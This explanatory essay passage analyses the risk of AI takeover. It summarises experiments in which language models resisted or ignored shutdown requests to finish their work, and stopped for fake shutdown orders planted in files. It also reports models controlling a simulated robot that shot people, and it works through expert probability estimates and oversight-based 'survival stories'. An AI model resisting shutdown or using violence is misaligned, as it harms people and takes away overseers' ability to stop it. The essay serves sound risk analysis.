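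Clear instructions to allow shutdown work better on some models than on others. For *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 at first resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. A request to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2 per cent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over everything else. Thorstad counts most of the results for the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance, and notes that nothing in the test would have caused serious harm.

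Newer models mostly stop when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted 63,000 shutdown requests into recordings of ordinary programming work and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. Overall, the models failed to comply with 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of requests, depending on the kind of work. The highest failure rate was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, writing that they had work to finish. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, it wrote that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

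An AI that stops for anybody would be easy to sabotage, so developers have a reason to train models to question shutdown orders. In a version of the test where models had no way to check requests, the researchers hid fake shutdown orders in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones.

If a million instances received a shutdown request and 1 per cent ignored it, 10,000 would keep working. Their operators could still end the programs from outside, and instances that are each trying to finish a different piece of code do not share a plan. Models have also interfered with the shutdown of other models, though they protected human colleagues about as readily.

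A violent takeover would involve harming people, and another recent experiment tested whether models would do so through a robot. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, put models in charge of a simulated delivery robot. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and went on with the delivery. Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a warehouse worker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. Models may behave differently in what looks like a game, and none of these models was trying to gain control of anything. But the results make it harder to assume that a model with a harmless assignment will refuse to use a robot violently.

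### What the published estimates measure

None of these experiments gives a probability of takeover, so the available numbers come from people's judgement. The three main estimates cover different events over different periods, and none of their headline questions mentions taking control through robots.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own. For each of 24 risks, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm the risk might cause by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

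The experts gave misalignment about a 17 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments took no new measures, and 9 per cent if they took sensible, affordable ones. For dangerous capabilities, which include deception, hacking and self-copying, the figures were about 22 and 12 per cent. These estimates cover catastrophic harm of any kind, not only takeover, so a misaligned trading program that lost $100 billion and was then switched off would count.

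The experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, around 800 million deaths, gave estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for 2030.

In the best-known of these, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The median answer was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

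The superforecasters' record doesn't prove them right. They expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2035, but one did so in 2025. Their question also excludes any takeover in which people survive, so an AI that ruled billions of living humans would not count.

Carlsmith's estimate comes closest to this subject. In a 2021 report, he divided the danger through 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

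| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AIs that can plan and act with an understanding of the world | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
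| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The table lists the chance of an attempt separately from the chance that it succeeds. Carlsmith put the chance of very damaging power-seeking at about 14 per cent and, if that happened, the chance of humans permanently losing control at 40 per cent. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Modest increases at several steps would be enough to produce that total, such as raising the two 65 per cent estimates to 75, the 80 to 92 and the two 40s to 46.

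Robots are part of the fifth step, together with money, weapons, persuasion and anything else that might let an AI keep control, and have no separate estimate. Readers therefore can't tell from the 40 per cent how much of the danger Carlsmith thought would remain if robots stayed clumsy for another fifty years.

### How a chain of steps behaves

Small changes in the probability of each step have a large effect on the probability of a takeover. If a takeover needs five independent things to happen and each has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Two people who both think every step is at least as likely as not can therefore differ tenfold in their estimates of a takeover's probability.

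Steps that have a common cause raise the total. Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes extremely capable. If it does, each of the five steps has a 90 per cent chance, and if it doesn't, each has 10 per cent. The average for each step is still 50 per cent. But the chance that all five happen is

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30 per cent,

ten times the figure for independent steps.

Commercial and military competition could also make both misalignment and access to machines more likely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a race between the United States and China would push both countries towards weaker safety practices. It might also lead them to give AI control of more military equipment.

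Carlsmith's probabilities allow for links like these, because each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. This is hard to do properly, because someone estimating the fifth step has to imagine that misaligned AIs have already done a trillion dollars of damage and consider how capable they must be to have done it. Yudkowsky thinks people routinely fail at this and get overall probabilities that are much too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

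The chance of an attempt and the chance of success are also linked because the AI chooses when to act. If it attempts a takeover only when it expects to win, attempts will be rare but will succeed more often than they would at random moments. Multiplying the average chance of an attempt by the average chance of success would then underestimate the chance of a successful takeover.

Other links between these factors lower the overall risk. An AI that waited for millions of robots to be built would depend less on people, but they would have more years to discover its plans. A failed attempt by one model could also lead governments to restrict the others.

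Having several possible routes to a takeover raises the overall chance of one, because only one route has to work. If three independent routes each had a 3 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 9 per cent. But the routes to a takeover aren't independent, since all of them need an AI that aims to take control. If the chance of such an AI were only 2 per cent, the chance of a takeover couldn't be higher than 2 per cent, however many routes there were.

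Leaving a necessary step out of the calculation treats it as certain. Suppose someone multiplies the chances of misalignment, co-operation, escape and access to robots and gets 10 per cent. If the AI must also maintain its own power stations and chip supply, and has a 20 per cent chance of managing that, the correct answer is 2 per cent. Many informal accounts leave out the need to replace human labour. Treating a step as necessary when some routes can skip it makes the estimate too low. Escape is one such step, because the AI in *AI 2027* succeeds without leaving its developer's computers.

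### Four ways for the chain to break

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne consider how humanity might survive powerful AI. They start with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of these premises. They describe two ways of rejecting each, which gives four "survival stories".

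In the first, a technical plateau, scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough. This is easier to believe of physical work than of purely intellectual work, because AI agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem this year. Lee's view that machines will need human help for decades is closest to this story, although he expects AI to keep improving.

The second is a cultural plateau, in which people could build such AI but ban it. A long delay, such as putting off superintelligence until 2040 as the AI Futures Project proposes, would have a similar effect while it lasted. The main obstacle is the race that Rendall and colleagues describe. A country may fear that its rival won't stop if it does, though a frightening accident might change that.

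In the third story, alignment, AI becomes extremely powerful but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity. It doesn't have to love people, as long as it has no reason to get rid of them. Amodei's doubts that power-seeking is inevitable fit this story. The story also gets some support from results in which models stopped when told to, though those models were too weak to take over.

In the fourth story, oversight, some powerful AIs have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. Drexler's proposals for preventing collusion would help, as would monitors and well-rehearsed shutdowns.

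Cappelen and his colleagues ask only whether AI would destroy humanity, so their scheme would count humanity as surviving even if AI permanently ruled the scattered survivors that RAND describes.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of coming true once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If each has a 20 per cent chance, it is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Anyone who defends a figure below 1 per cent must therefore be very confident in at least one story or fairly confident in all of them.

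A technical obstacle might last for a century without anyone maintaining it, but oversight has to work every year. If oversight had a 1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 63 per cent over a century and less than 10 per cent over ten years. Oversight is therefore much more likely to succeed if it only has to last until researchers learn how to give AI systems goals that people can trust.
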